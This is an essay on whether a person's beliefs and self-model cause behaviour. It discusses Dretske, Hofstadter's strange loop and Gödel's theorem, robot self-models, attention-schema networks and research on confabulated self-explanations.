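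Another difficulty is that a state can indicate many things at once. C was also correlated with Ana's not carrying a lighter and not having bought cigarettes for months. Dretske says that C represents only the fact that explains how it came to control movement. Lockery and Stich reply with the example of a bird that has learned to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. Some monarchs taste fine, and so do viceroys, which look like monarchs. Dretske's rule implies that the bird's internal state represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, although all these butterflies activate it equally. Lockery and Stich conclude that his account works for simple learning in animals but is too coarse for human beliefs.

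### Past wiring and present action

When Ana's colleague held out the packet, Ana's brain was already set up to respond as it did. Dretske may have explained how it got that way, but we wanted to know whether what she believes now affects what she does now.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, develops this objection. He argues that if a person had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he does by his reasons, although he would have no history of learning. Ludwig also objects that, on Dretske's account, C gains its content only by coming to cause M, so its content cannot explain why it came to cause M. The fact that C indicated something earlier explains this instead.

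A further objection is that one belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. Ludwig's example is the belief that someone has insulted you, which might make you return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. Similarly, Ana's belief that she is a non-smoker might lead her to tick a box on an unfamiliar hotel form. The fact that C once came to control head-shaking does not explain why it now makes her tick the box.

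Despite their criticisms, Lockery and Stich think we need this kind of history to explain why one rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin does not. That is a good reason to study how the rats learned. But if their brains were now in the same state, both rats would press the lever, whatever had happened to them before.

### Content that tracks and is tracked

Another defence of content relies on Ana's present surroundings, in which her brain states reliably go together with her beliefs. If she had thought of herself as a smoker, her brain would have been in a different state, and she would probably have taken the cigarette. Someone on a planet without tobacco could have the same brain state and a different belief, but this does not matter, because when we ask what would have happened if Ana had not had her belief, we are usually asking about surroundings like her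 own.

The same reasoning applies to the vending machine. If the coin had not been a quarter, it would probably have been a dime or a nickel, and the machine would have rejected it, so being a quarter made a difference. In a town full of good counterfeits, the coin might easily have been a counterfeit that the machine would have accepted, so being a quarter would have made no difference. If causes are difference-makers, then what counts as a cause depends partly on which alternatives we consider, so the answer can change from one town to another even though the machine works in exactly the same way.

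A single "if" statement is weak evidence, because it might be true only by accident. Stronger evidence would come from changing the content in several ways and seeing whether behaviour changes to match. If Ana believed that she smoked only at weddings, she would refuse a cigarette outside the office and accept one at a reception. If she thought of herself as a pipe smoker, she might turn down the cigarette but ask about the tobacco. If her belief were merely weaker, we would expect her to hesitate or give in more often. We could work out from the belief's content, but not from its strength, which occasions or kinds of tobacco make the difference.

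By this test, the soprano's words play no part in breaking the glass, but they can affect what her audience does. If she sings "fire" instead of "love" on the same note, the glass still breaks, but people who understand her may run for the exits. The same sound reaches the glass and the listeners, but only the listeners have learned to respond differently to different words. Dretske's account of learning can help explain why their responses match what the words mean. Hofstadter, who takes a symbol's meaning to be its alignment with things in the world, also needs such a match if his symbols are to guide behaviour.

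## The self as a symbol: Hofstadter's strange loop

Hofstadter holds that a symbol in the brain has meaning because it stays in step with something outside it, reliably and over a long time, and that it needs nothing more. He contrasts this with the French film *La Femme du boulanger*, in which a baker's wife and a cat both stray from home and come back at the same time. The screenwriter arranged the parallel as a joke, and no viewer expects the wife and the cat to keep moving in step for months.

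*Search the soul, boggle the mind*, a 2007 review in Times Higher Education, objects that Hofstadter first defines symbols without reference to meaning and then writes as if brains understood them. It adds that meaning also depends on context and speakers' intentions. Tracking something is not the same as understanding it, since the metal strip in a thermostat tracks the temperature. Tracking is also a looser standard than Dretske's, which tries to pick out one of the many things a state is correlated with. But a symbol could guide behaviour sensibly just by tracking the world well, and one of the things it could track is the creature that has it.

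### How a self-symbol forms

A video camera pointed at its own screen takes in an image of that screen but does not perceive anything. For Hofstadter, perception means that a huge number of small signals activate a few symbols. The smell in an airport sets off countless tiny events in a traveller's nose. These may activate her symbols for "sweet" and "smell" or, if she is hungry and knows the place, her symbol for a particular bakery. Expectations also send signals from the symbols towards the senses.

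A creature that sorts its surroundings like this will eventually sort itself too. Hofstadter doubts that mosquitoes have any symbols, but he thinks a dog knows that a certain paw is its own and can often tell when its owner is unhappy with it. People go much further because they can combine concepts without limit. They make "parent" from "mother" and "father", and then "grandmother" from "parent". They also remember episodes from decades ago, imagine the future and think about what might have been. So Ana can think of herself as someone who used to smoke, who plans never to start again, and who might easily have kept smoking.

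The self-symbol then grows through a repeating cycle:

1. Ana does something.
2. She perceives the results, including other people's reactions, using categories she already has.
3. These perceptions slightly change her symbol for herself.
4. The changed symbol influences what she does next.

In Hofstadter's example, a basketball player practising a hook shot notices whether the ball goes in, not what his muscle fibres do, and after hundreds of attempts he has a fair idea of how good he is. Other people's reactions teach him about his character. When Hofstadter was about six, he told his class that he could smile just like Hopalong Cassidy, a cowboy hero, and demonstrated. A child whose classmates like his smile will try it again, and a child who keeps hearing that he is shy or funny will come to see himself that way. Hofstadter is sure that his classmates' reaction helped to form him, but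 he barely remembers it, so he must be inferring its influence from his theory.

The self-symbol becomes stable over the years. Hofstadter compares this to the screech of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, which soon settles at one pitch. By then the self-symbol also seems to be the source of everything its owner does. If a friend asks a man why he cycled to a building, he may say that he wanted to practise the piano to learn a piece by Bach. If she asks why he wants to learn it, he can say only that he does. His explanations stop at "I want" because he cannot perceive the neural activity behind the wanting.

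### What makes a loop strange

Ordinary feedback occurs whenever the output of a process affects its input, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. In a strange loop, as Hofstadter defines it, each step also seems to lead up to a higher level of abstraction, but the series ends where it began. His best-known example is M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, in which a left hand and a right hand draw each other. An artist is on a higher level than a drawing, so each hand seems to be above the other.

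This loop exists only in the picture, since Escher drew both hands. Nenu distinguishes such apparent loops from genuine ones and counts the loop in Hofstadter's account of the mind as apparent. The neurons are outside the tangle of symbols, just as Escher is outside the tangle of hands. The self-symbol seems to act on the levels below it because people can think about themselves but cannot perceive what their neurons are doing.

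Hofstadter says that video feedback is not a strange loop because the camera only passes dots of light around a circuit, whereas a person's loop includes a step up from raw signals to symbols. That step is not enough to give a system an "I". Shortly before he wrote his 2007 book, a robot car called Stanley drove itself across the Nevada desert. Such a car's loop also has a step up, since it must classify what its sensors pick up as road or rock, steer accordingly, and then classify what it meets next. Yet Hofstadter denied that Stanley had an "I" and said that its loop was not strange enough. It lacked a rich representation of its own actions and goals, with memories, expectations and thoughts about narrow escapes. Strangeness in his sense is therefore a matter of degree, and much of it depends on how detailed the self-model is.

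### Gödel's sentence, step by step

Hofstadter's example of a strange loop that is not an illusion comes from logic. Between 1910 and 1913, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published *Principia Mathematica*, a system of axioms and rules for proving mathematical truths. Russell tried to keep self-reference out of it because it can lead to paradox. "This sentence is not true", for example, is not true if it is true, and true if it is not. In 1931 Gödel showed that self-reference could get back in through ordinary arithmetic.

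1. **Turn formulas into numbers.** Give every sign a code, such as 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". To encode the formula "0 = 0", raise the first three prime numbers to the powers 1, 2 and 1 and multiply the results: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone who knows the code can recover the formula from the number 90.
2. **Turn provability into arithmetic.** A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. Anyone can check a proof by looking only at its signs, so one can also check it by calculating with their numbers. "Formula 90 has a proof" then becomes a claim about the number 90, just as "90 is even" is. Hofstadter calls the numbers of provable formulas "prim".
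3. **Build a formula about its own number.** Gödel constructed a formula, which we can call G, whose number is *g* and which states that *g* is not prim. G is too short to contain its own enormous number written out in full, so it describes how to calculate that number.

English allows a similar trick, as in this sentence: "Has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation. It refers to the result of taking a phrase and putting the same phrase in quotation marks in front of it. That result is the whole sentence, so the sentence is about itself although it never uses the words "this sentence".

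G can therefore be read both as an arithmetical claim about one gigantic number and, by someone who knows the code, as "G has no proof".

Now suppose G had a proof. Then *g* would be prim, and because checking a proof takes only calculation, the system could also prove that *g* is prim. But G states that *g* is not prim, so the system would have proved two contradictory things. Therefore, if the system is consistent, G has no proof. That is what G states, so G is true.

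This is an unusual way to learn that a statement has no proof. Nobody can tell just from its meaning whether the claim that there are infinitely many perfect numbers has a proof. (A perfect number, such as 6 or 28, equals the sum of its smaller divisors.) Mathematicians normally have to try one approach after another. Hofstadter compares Gödel to explorers who photograph a peak from a satellite and can tell from the summit alone that no route will ever reach it. Someone who could read G only as arithmetic might search for a proof for centuries without learning why every attempt failed. Hofstadter concludes that the hidden meaning of a formula can have "a peculiar kind of 'downward' causal power".

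### From formulas to brains

Hofstadter thinks brains resemble the formal system of *Principia Mathematica* in several ways. Neither the signs of *Principia* nor the firings of neurons mean anything until they correspond to something. Prim numbers correspond to provable formulas, and symbols in the brain correspond to events in the world. Once either system is rich enough, some of its patterns come to be about the system itself, even if its designer tried to prevent this. As an illustration, he tells of a mother who banned toy guns, only for her son to chew a peanut-butter sandwich into the shape of a pistol.

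The most important parallel concerns explanation. The meaning of G explains why nobody will find a proof of it, and nothing in the arithmetic alone suggests this. Similarly, Ana's view of herself explains her refusal, while a list of neural firings would not explain it to most people. In a later preface to his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which Nenu quotes, Hofstadter infers that "a mere pattern called 'I' can shove around inanimate particles in the brain".

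Hofstadter also points out that mathematicians knew the arithmetical reading first and needed Gödel to find the other one, whereas people are familiar with their own hopes and beliefs long before they hear about neurons. He invents a planet whose inhabitants read long formulas as messages such as "I am edible" and refuse to believe that the same formulas are about numbers. He thinks we are in much the same position with our own brains. This could explain why people find it so hard to doubt that the "I" is in charge, but it is not evidence that they are right.

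The physicist Klaas Landsman, reviewing the book for Physics Today in 2007, noticed that the two loops refer back to different levels. In Gödel's loop, the higher reading is about the lowest level, the formulas themselves, whereas a person's symbols are about other symbols and not about neurons. Landsman adds that the symbols do refer to neurons in scientific papers on the subject, but those papers do not produce consciousness.

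Hofstadter could answer that a person's loop also passes through the lower levels, since Ana's symbols move her muscles and the results come back to her as raw signals. That is true, but it weakens the analogy with G, because the steps in Ana's loop are causes and effects, while G is connected to itself only by what it refers to.

### Where the analogy fails

Nenu accepts that Hofstadter never claimed to have a version of Gödel's theorem for brains, but objects that without one we learn little from the comparison. Logicians have a general theorem for building sentences like G, but nobody has a corresponding method for self-symbols. Someone looking for the self in a brain "from above" does not know which patterns to look at.

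Another difference is that a formal system has infinitely many sentences like G, none more central than the rest, while a person has one dominant self-symbol. That symbol changes throughout her life and disappears when she dies. Hofstadter explains its dominance by how often it is active and how much it connects to. Its activity would also make it a plausible cause of behaviour, whereas formulas like G are never active.

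Nenu also asks why a brain that represents the world must come to represent its own representing. He finds the idea plausible but thinks nobody can confirm or refute it with today's methods. The story about hook shots and smiles describes how a self-symbol changes once a creature can apply its categories to itself, but it does not explain how neurons make that possible, so it does not answer Nenu's question.

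The word "cause" is also a problem, because nothing happens in arithmetic. The meaning of G can be a reason why no proof exists, but it cannot make anything happen. Hofstadter's domino computer raises the same difficulty, since 641 is necessarily prime, just as G necessarily has no proof in a consistent system. By contrast, if the "I" moves particles in a brain, it does so at a particular time and might not have done so.

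Nenu uses chess to show that explanations from above do not require self-reference. In the example, a white bishop has left its starting square, although the two pawns that blocked its way out have never moved. It cannot be a new bishop that White gained by promoting a pawn, because all eight white pawns are still on the board. A player can see, without trying any moves, that no legal series of them leads to this position. This is a much simpler example than Gödel's of a high-level fact that explains why every low-level search will fail.

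Nenu even denies that the meaning of such a formula always settles whether it has a proof. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a formula that states that it has a proof. By Hofstadter's reasoning it should have one, and it does if provability is expressed in arithmetic in the usual way. But Nenu reports results by the logicians Albert Visser and Lavinia Picollo that use other ways of expressing provability. In one case the system can prove neither the formula nor its negation, and in another it can prove the negation. Hofstadter could reply that he had only the usual way in mind, but then the explanation depends on how the formula was built as well as on what it means.

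The same is true of G. The argument that G has no proof relies on what G means, but also on the system being consistent and able to check proofs. If a self-symbol affects behaviour because of what it represents, that too must depend on how the symbol is connected to the rest of the brain, and we learn nothing about those connections from the analogy with Gödel.

### A marble that was not there

Hofstadter once grasped about a hundred envelopes in a small cardboard box and felt what seemed to be a marble among them. He searched but found no marble. Each envelope had a thick spot at the point of its flap, where three layers of paper and some glue overlapped. Squeezed together, a hundred of these spots felt like a hard ball about half an inch across. He thinks the feeling of having a solid "I" inside oneself is the same kind of illusion.

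Near the end of the book he puts this more strongly, in a dialogue. A character who defends his theory calls the "I" "a hallucination hallucinated by a hallucination" and compares believing in it to believing that the sun goes round the earth. People cannot live without the belief, but the "I" has no place in physics. If we describe the brain as particles, the character says, the "I" vanishes and so does its power to push anything downwards.

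Other passages treat the "I" as something real that has effects. Hofstadter says it is fortunate that some strange loops are real, because selves are strange loops and we would otherwise all be illusions. He writes that, for most purposes, the truest way to think about a brain with symbols is to see ideas and desires as pushing its microscopic parts around. He also quotes the psychoanalyst Karen Horney, who thought the idealized image people form of themselves was partly fictitious but had "a very real influence on its creator".

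Several reviewers objected to this. The reviewer in Times Higher Education was puzzled to find Hofstadter calling the "I" a delusion and a social convention so late in the book, and replied that things created by convention can be perfectly real. A banknote, for example, has its value by convention and can still buy things. Landsman pointed out that one could just as well call the everyday world a mirage produced by quantum physics, and he could not see what anyone would gain by it. Physics World's reviewer found the "I myth" the least convincing part of the theory.

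### What exactly is the illusion?

Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, a more sympathetic review, describes a narrower illusion, in which people perceive the "I" as the thing that pushes and moves and never suspect that it might be shorthand for countless tiny events. If Hofstadter means only this, the two sets of passages are consistent.

Hofstadter felt real resistance from a hard spot in the box, but he mistook it for a glass ball. If he had staggered the envelopes so that their flaps no longer lined up, the hard spot would have disappeared and his fingers would have closed further. The hard spot therefore made a difference to where his fingers stopped.

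In the same way, Ana may be wrong to think that a single, indivisible "I" inside her starts her actions. A pattern spread across much of her brain could still represent her as a non-smoker, and she might have taken the cigarette if that pattern had been different. The pattern has many parts and causes of its own, so it is not where the chain of causes begins. Hofstadter makes a similar point when he calls the naive view of the "I" a reliable and indispensable distortion.

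The other character in his dialogue asks who the brain is tricking if there is no "I". This reading also helps answer that question, because Ana herself can be the one who is mistaken. She is a whole person whose model of herself contains a false idea of how she works, and she does not need a second, inner self to hold the false belief.

But the passage about particles does not fit. The character says that when the brain is described as a collection of particles, beliefs, desires and memories disappear along with the "I", not only the idea of a single mover. That is a poor reason to call any of them illusions, since a particle description leaves out cigarettes too. The comparison with the sun is also misleading, because the old and new astronomy contradict each other, whereas descriptions of Ana at different levels do not. Hofstadter's position is consistent only if he gives up this part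 of the argument.

### Does the self-symbol do anything?

Even if the self-symbol is real, it might not be what makes Ana refuse. Most of Hofstadter's account of how the self-symbol grows describes how her actions affect her picture of herself. He also says that the self-symbol triggers external actions "galore", but adds in brackets that this is how the causality appears to the self-symbol.

Suppose Ana always refuses cigarettes because the smell makes her feel sick. She would still see herself refusing and hear her friends call her a non-smoker. Since she cannot perceive what her neurons are doing, she might well conclude that she refuses because of the kind of person she is. Her self-symbol would grow, stabilize and seem to control her actions, as Hofstadter describes, without having any effect on her refusals. His theory therefore predicts that people will believe an "I" causes their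 actions whether or not the self-symbol has any effect.

Critics of the book raise a related problem about consciousness. The reviewer in Physics World remarks that most of his conscious thoughts are not about himself, and that Gödel's sentences refer to themselves without being conscious. Blackmore, in *What Am I?*, finds that the loop makes sense of moments of self-awareness but asks about the rest of the time. The same question applies to the self-symbol's effect on behaviour. Ana probably does not think about what kind of person she is when she opens a door or steps round a puddle. If her self-symbol affects her behaviour only when it is active, it may have little influence for most of the day, even if it strongly influences how she responds when someone offers her a cigarette.

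Horney's idealized image is the nearest thing in these chapters to evidence that self-models have effects. A woman who greatly overestimates her willpower may quit smoking partly because of that belief. But she may instead think highly of her willpower because she has already found it easy to quit. Only an experiment could tell these explanations apart, and Landsman complains that Hofstadter's book cites no serious laboratory experiments.

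## Self-models as parts of a control system

Engineers can edit a machine's self-model, which may be a block of numbers in its memory, and then watch how the machine behaves. Nobody can yet edit Ana's picture of herself directly in her brain.

### Three conditions for steering

A self-model steers a system's behaviour if it meets three conditions:

1. Information: some state of the system carries information about the system itself.
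2. Use: the process that selects the system's actions uses that state.
3. Matching change: changing that state alone changes behaviour in the way its content would predict.

The phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low meets all three. Its estimate of the charge rises and falls with the actual charge, and the dimming program reads the estimate. If an engineer intervenes on the estimate, in Woodward's sense, by overwriting it with 5 per cent while the battery is full, the screen dims.

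If the phone also keeps a log of its own temperature that no program reads, the log carries information about the phone but does not control it. Matching change is the hardest condition to establish, because breaking almost any working part of a machine changes what it does. If deleting the battery estimate made the phone crash, we would learn that the software needs the estimate, but not that the screen responds to the charge level it represents. To show that, the engineer has to replace one value with another and get the behaviour that suits the new value.

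### What the regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) offers a proof that seems to support the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If that claim is true, a brain that controls itself would logically need a self-model.

In their set-up, a system is in some state *s*, a regulator takes some action *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. Regulation is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. The measure of variation is entropy, H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy follows a function *h* : S → R, which assigns one action to each state of the system.

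Imagine a building in weather that is cold, mild or hot, with a regulator that can heat, cool or do nothing. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes heats on cold days and sometimes does nothing, so that the building ends up at 20 degrees on some cold days and 10 on others.
2. If the regulator shifted its choices towards whichever of these temperatures was already more common overall, the entropy would fall.
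3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. Whatever the weather, all the actions that an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome.
4. We can then keep one of those actions for each kind of weather and discard the rest without affecting the outcome. What remains is a function from weather to actions.

A regulator that chose between two equally good heaters by tossing a coin would also be optimal, but its actions would not be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators are not models and call them "unnecessarily complex". The word "every" in their title is therefore too strong.

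The word "model" is a bigger problem. In Conant and Ashby's sense, a regulator is a model of the weather if its actions depend on the weather in a fixed way. The rule "heat when cold, cool when hot" is enough, and if heating were best in all weathers, a heater that was always on would qualify too. Neither contains a separate state that represents the weather and that another process uses. Their inference that a successful and efficient brain must form models of its environment therefore establishes much less than it seems to. The theorem also concerns a model of whatever the regulator controls, which need not include the regulator itself.

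Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. If an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as new signals arrive. Those beliefs may be trivial. For example, the theorem applies to a doorstop holding a door open, and an observer can interpret the doorstop as having a single, unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Virgo and colleagues stress that the model these beliefs form belongs as much to the observer as to the agent, and that it is a model of the environment even when the agent regulates only itself.

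A doorstop with only one state cannot carry information, so it fails the first condition for steering. We have to look at how a controller works to find out whether it contains a self-model.

### A robot that inferred its own shape

In 2006 the engineers Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints and gave it no description of how its parts fitted together. It worked this out as follows:

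1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. Its software generated 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body that might have tilted in the same way.
3. The software searched for a movement about which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot performed it. The result helped to rule out bad candidates.
4. After 16 rounds, the software took the most accurate candidate and searched for a sequence of movements that would carry this simulated body forward.
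5. The real robot performed that sequence.

The robot found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs. Two versions that chose their test movements at random succeeded in 7 and 8. The engineers then planned 30 gaits using the best model from all the runs. The real robot did not travel exactly as predicted, probably because friction is hard to simulate, but it generally moved forward, which it did not do with random movements.

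Next, the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The robot started from its old self-model and estimated the leg's new length with an average error of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres for the two versions that moved at random. It then planned a different gait and moved forward again.

The planner used this self-model as its only source of information about the body, so a different model would have produced a different gait. But the recovery does not isolate the model's effect, because the damage had also changed the leg.

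Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, did isolate it, using a simulated arm with seven joints. They compared two self-models that differed only in the positions and directions of the joint axes. One set of axes came from measured movements of the arm's tip and the other from camera images. The arm missed its targets by an average of 2.3 millimetres with the first set and 7.6 millimetres with the second, and the second did worse on all 200 targets. In both cases, the commands would have brought the tip to within about 0.03 millimetres of the target if the self-model had been correct. The arm's movements therefore changed to suit the body its self-model represented, as the last condition requires.

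Other robots have learned models of their bodies from camera images. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) trained a robot arm on video from a single camera until it could predict which parts of space it would fill at any setting of its joints. The arm used these predictions to trace a spiral and steer around obstacles. When the researchers fitted a bent part, the mismatch between the camera images and the predictions revealed the damage, and retraining made the predictions accurate again. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), a legged robot with a damaged hind leg retrained its self-model in a similar way and used it to walk forward.

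A robot can also recover from damage without revising a self-model. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) describes how a damaged robot can choose a gait by using stored profiles of how each one performs when repeated and briefly testing the promising ones. An observer therefore can't tell from a robot's recovery alone whether it updated a model of its body.

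A self-model can also represent a system's internal workings. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network changes parts of its own structure, learns to predict the effects, and uses those predictions to guide later changes.

### The attention schema

Attention is how a brain handles a few things in depth at the expense of others. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, which he calls the attention schema, after the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and position. *Illusionism Big and Small* compares attention to a virtual arm because, like a real one, it moves around and takes hold of objects, and the brain may need a model to control it.

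*The attention schema theory* argues that the brain is "almost certain" to have a model of its own attention, because attention is complex and efficient control requires an internal model. The regulator theorem cannot support a conclusion this strong, so the theory needs evidence that an attention schema helps control attention.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, looked for it with a simulated game of catch. A ball falls through a ten-by-ten-pixel grid, first diagonally and then straight down, and a neural network has to catch it with a paddle. Random noise hides the ball everywhere except inside a movable three-by-three-pixel square, the spotlight of attention. At each of ten steps, the network gains half a point if the spotlight contains the ball and loses half a point otherwise. It gains two points for catching the ball and loses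 two for missing it.

The attention schema is a second grid, which shows where the spotlight is but gives no information about the ball. After 150,000 practice games, networks with this grid scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking the ball and about 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. When the researchers blanked the grid after training, both scores fell sharply. Networks trained without the grid reached only about 0.4 for tracking.

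The spotlight appears on the main grid as a clear patch in the noise, so these networks did not fail simply because they lacked information about its location. The information was available in a less convenient form, and Wilterson and Graziano allow that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to use it.

They had also wired the schema to copy the spotlight's position. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, instead gave a network a square on a second grid that it could move as it liked. With practice, the position of this square came to carry information about the position of the spotlight. These are the average scores in their version of the game:

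| Network | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned schema | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Exact copy wired in | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Learned schema, moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Learned schema, removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without a schema | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The learned schema represented the spotlight's position only roughly. A separate network could work out the exact position from the schema alone only 61 per cent of the time, but from the schema and the main grid together it could do so 81 per cent of the time. The rough schema worked as well as an exact copy because it only had to supply information that the network could not get from the main grid.

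Piefke and colleagues also varied the noise. In one version of the game, the noise turned every pixel outside the spotlight black, which made the spotlight easy to see. The square still carried information about the spotlight's position, so the network had a model of its own attention. But that model contributed little to the network's performance, since moving the square at random hardly affected the score.

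Blanking or scrambling a schema shows that a network relies on it, but shifting the wired-in copy two columns to the left would be a more precise test. If the network uses what the copy represents to steer its spotlight, it should move the spotlight too far to the right.

An attention schema may also help an agent interact with others. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), networks with a schema were better at judging what other networks were attending to, and their own attention was easier for other networks to judge. Pairs of them also did better at painting a scene together.

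For people, the evidence is less direct. Wilterson and Graziano cite experiments in which something draws a person's attention without her being aware of it. She then cannot deliberately keep her attention on it, or ignore it if it is a distraction. Graziano explains this by proposing that awareness of a thing depends on the attention schema, so someone unaware of it lacks the model she needs to control her attention to it. But this assumes that the model that helps control attention is also the source of people's reports of awareness. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that showing a model would help with control does not establish this.

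### Steering by a wrong model

The four-legged robot repaired its self-model after losing part of a leg. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) asked whether this was necessary. They objected that Bongard's method can waste time improving parts of the model that do not matter for the task. Their six-legged robot kept a simulation of its intact body even after it lost a leg or a motor failed.

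The robot's software searched for good gaits in this outdated simulation. Occasionally the robot tried one for three seconds and compared the distance it covered with the simulation's prediction. It gradually learned which gaits worked as predicted and favoured those. For example, a gait that holds a broken leg off the ground works about as well on the damaged robot as in the simulation. After 25 trials and about 20 minutes, the robot walked substantially better than with Bongard's method.

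The robot's record of which gaits had failed gave it some information about its damaged body, but it did not need to find out which leg was broken. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum et al., 2026) describes a soft robotic wrist that takes a similar shortcut. The wrist estimates the forces on it from its own changes in shape. When someone cuts or melts it, it blends the predictions of several representative damaged wrists until they fit its new measurements. This takes less than a minute and does not identify the damage exactly.

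How accurate a self-model must be depends on the task. Chen and Tan's arm also picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. With the worse set of axes, it misplaced them by an average of 19 millimetres instead of 3, but it still completed all 50 trials. The same model would be too inaccurate for threading a needle.

A system can also have trouble detecting errors in its own self-model. When Chen and Tan used each model to draw pictures of the arm, the pictures were about equally good, although one model's predictions of the tip's position were nearly 14 times worse. In a simulated four-legged robot, the worse model even came closer to its targets by its own calculations, and only measuring where the feet landed revealed that the real errors in foot position were nearly ten times larger.

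### Transparent self-models

People find it hard to notice that they have a self-model. In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls a self-model transparent if its owner cannot recognize it as a model. He argues that we experience the content of our self-model but not the processes that construct it, much as we look through a clean window without seeing the glass. Ana feels like a non-smoker without feeling that her brain represents her as one. Metzinger concludes that there are no selves, only self-models that their owners mistake for selves.

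For example, people who have lost an arm may still feel a phantom limb because their body schema still includes the arm, and knowing that it is gone does not stop the feeling. Graziano thinks awareness involves a similar mistake. The attention schema leaves out neurons and synapses, so people describe their awareness as something non-physical that reaches out and takes hold of things. Wilterson and Graziano call this a caricature of attention rather than an illusion, because a caricature depicts something real.

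Transparency probably saves effort, because a person could not catch a ball while checking whether her model of her arm was correct, but it makes errors in the model harder to find. Bongard's robot, by contrast, had 15 competing self-models and a procedure for finding the inaccurate ones. Both arrangements can guide movement, so a self-model does not have to be transparent to steer behaviour. As with Hofstadter's mirage, self-models could have effects even if Metzinger is right that there are no selves.

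### Self-governing systems

The philosopher Jenann Ismael, whose books include *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), distinguishes self-governing systems from merely self-organizing ones. In a self-organizing flock of starlings, each bird responds to its neighbours, and the flock turns although no part of it represents the whole. A self-governing system combines information from its parts into a single representation of itself and its situation, and uses this to decide what the whole system will do. On a ship, for example, the crew take readings, mark the ship's position on a chart, and use that position to set the course.

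Bongard's robot shows that a self-governing brain does not need an inner equivalent of a ship's human navigator. The robot's planner coordinated eight joints only by varying the movements, testing them on the self-model and keeping the ones that worked best.

Ana might be either kind of system when she refuses the cigarette, and she would shake her head and say the same words in both cases. Her refusal could emerge from the smell, her habits and the look on her colleague's face, as a flock's turn emerges from the movements of its birds, without her picture of herself playing any part. Or her brain could combine these influences with what it represents about her, such as her year without smoking and her plans for the next one, and produce a response that depends on the result.

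## Human self-explanations that come after the act

If Ana's colleague asked why she had turned down the cigarette, she would say that she doesn't smoke. Her answer doesn't prove that her self-model steered her, because she might have inferred it from what she had just done, as her colleague could have. Psychologists have found many cases in which people confidently explain their behaviour with reasons that had little to do with it.

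### Choosing between identical stockings

In a survey described in 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

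In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. But the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

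Some of these explanations may have been true. One student in ten would have given the expected answer unprompted, so about half of those who gave it after learning the pairs would have given it anyway, and some of them may really have been thinking of their mothers' laundry. The experiment shows that the students as a group overlooked an influence, but it doesn't show which students were wrong.

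The stockings are also an unusual case, because nobody had a good reason to prefer one pair, so something trivial had to decide the choice. That factor varies between experiments. According to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, several other researchers found that people favour the middle of a row. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people are wrong about choices for which they do have reasons.

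In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. They then rated how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44. In a similar study of films, the correlation was 0.57.

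Other people saw the same choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly, but they were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. The choosers therefore seem to have known something that they could not have inferred by watching themselves. The task made accurate reports easier than they often are in daily life, because the choosers knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes also relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without these people, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

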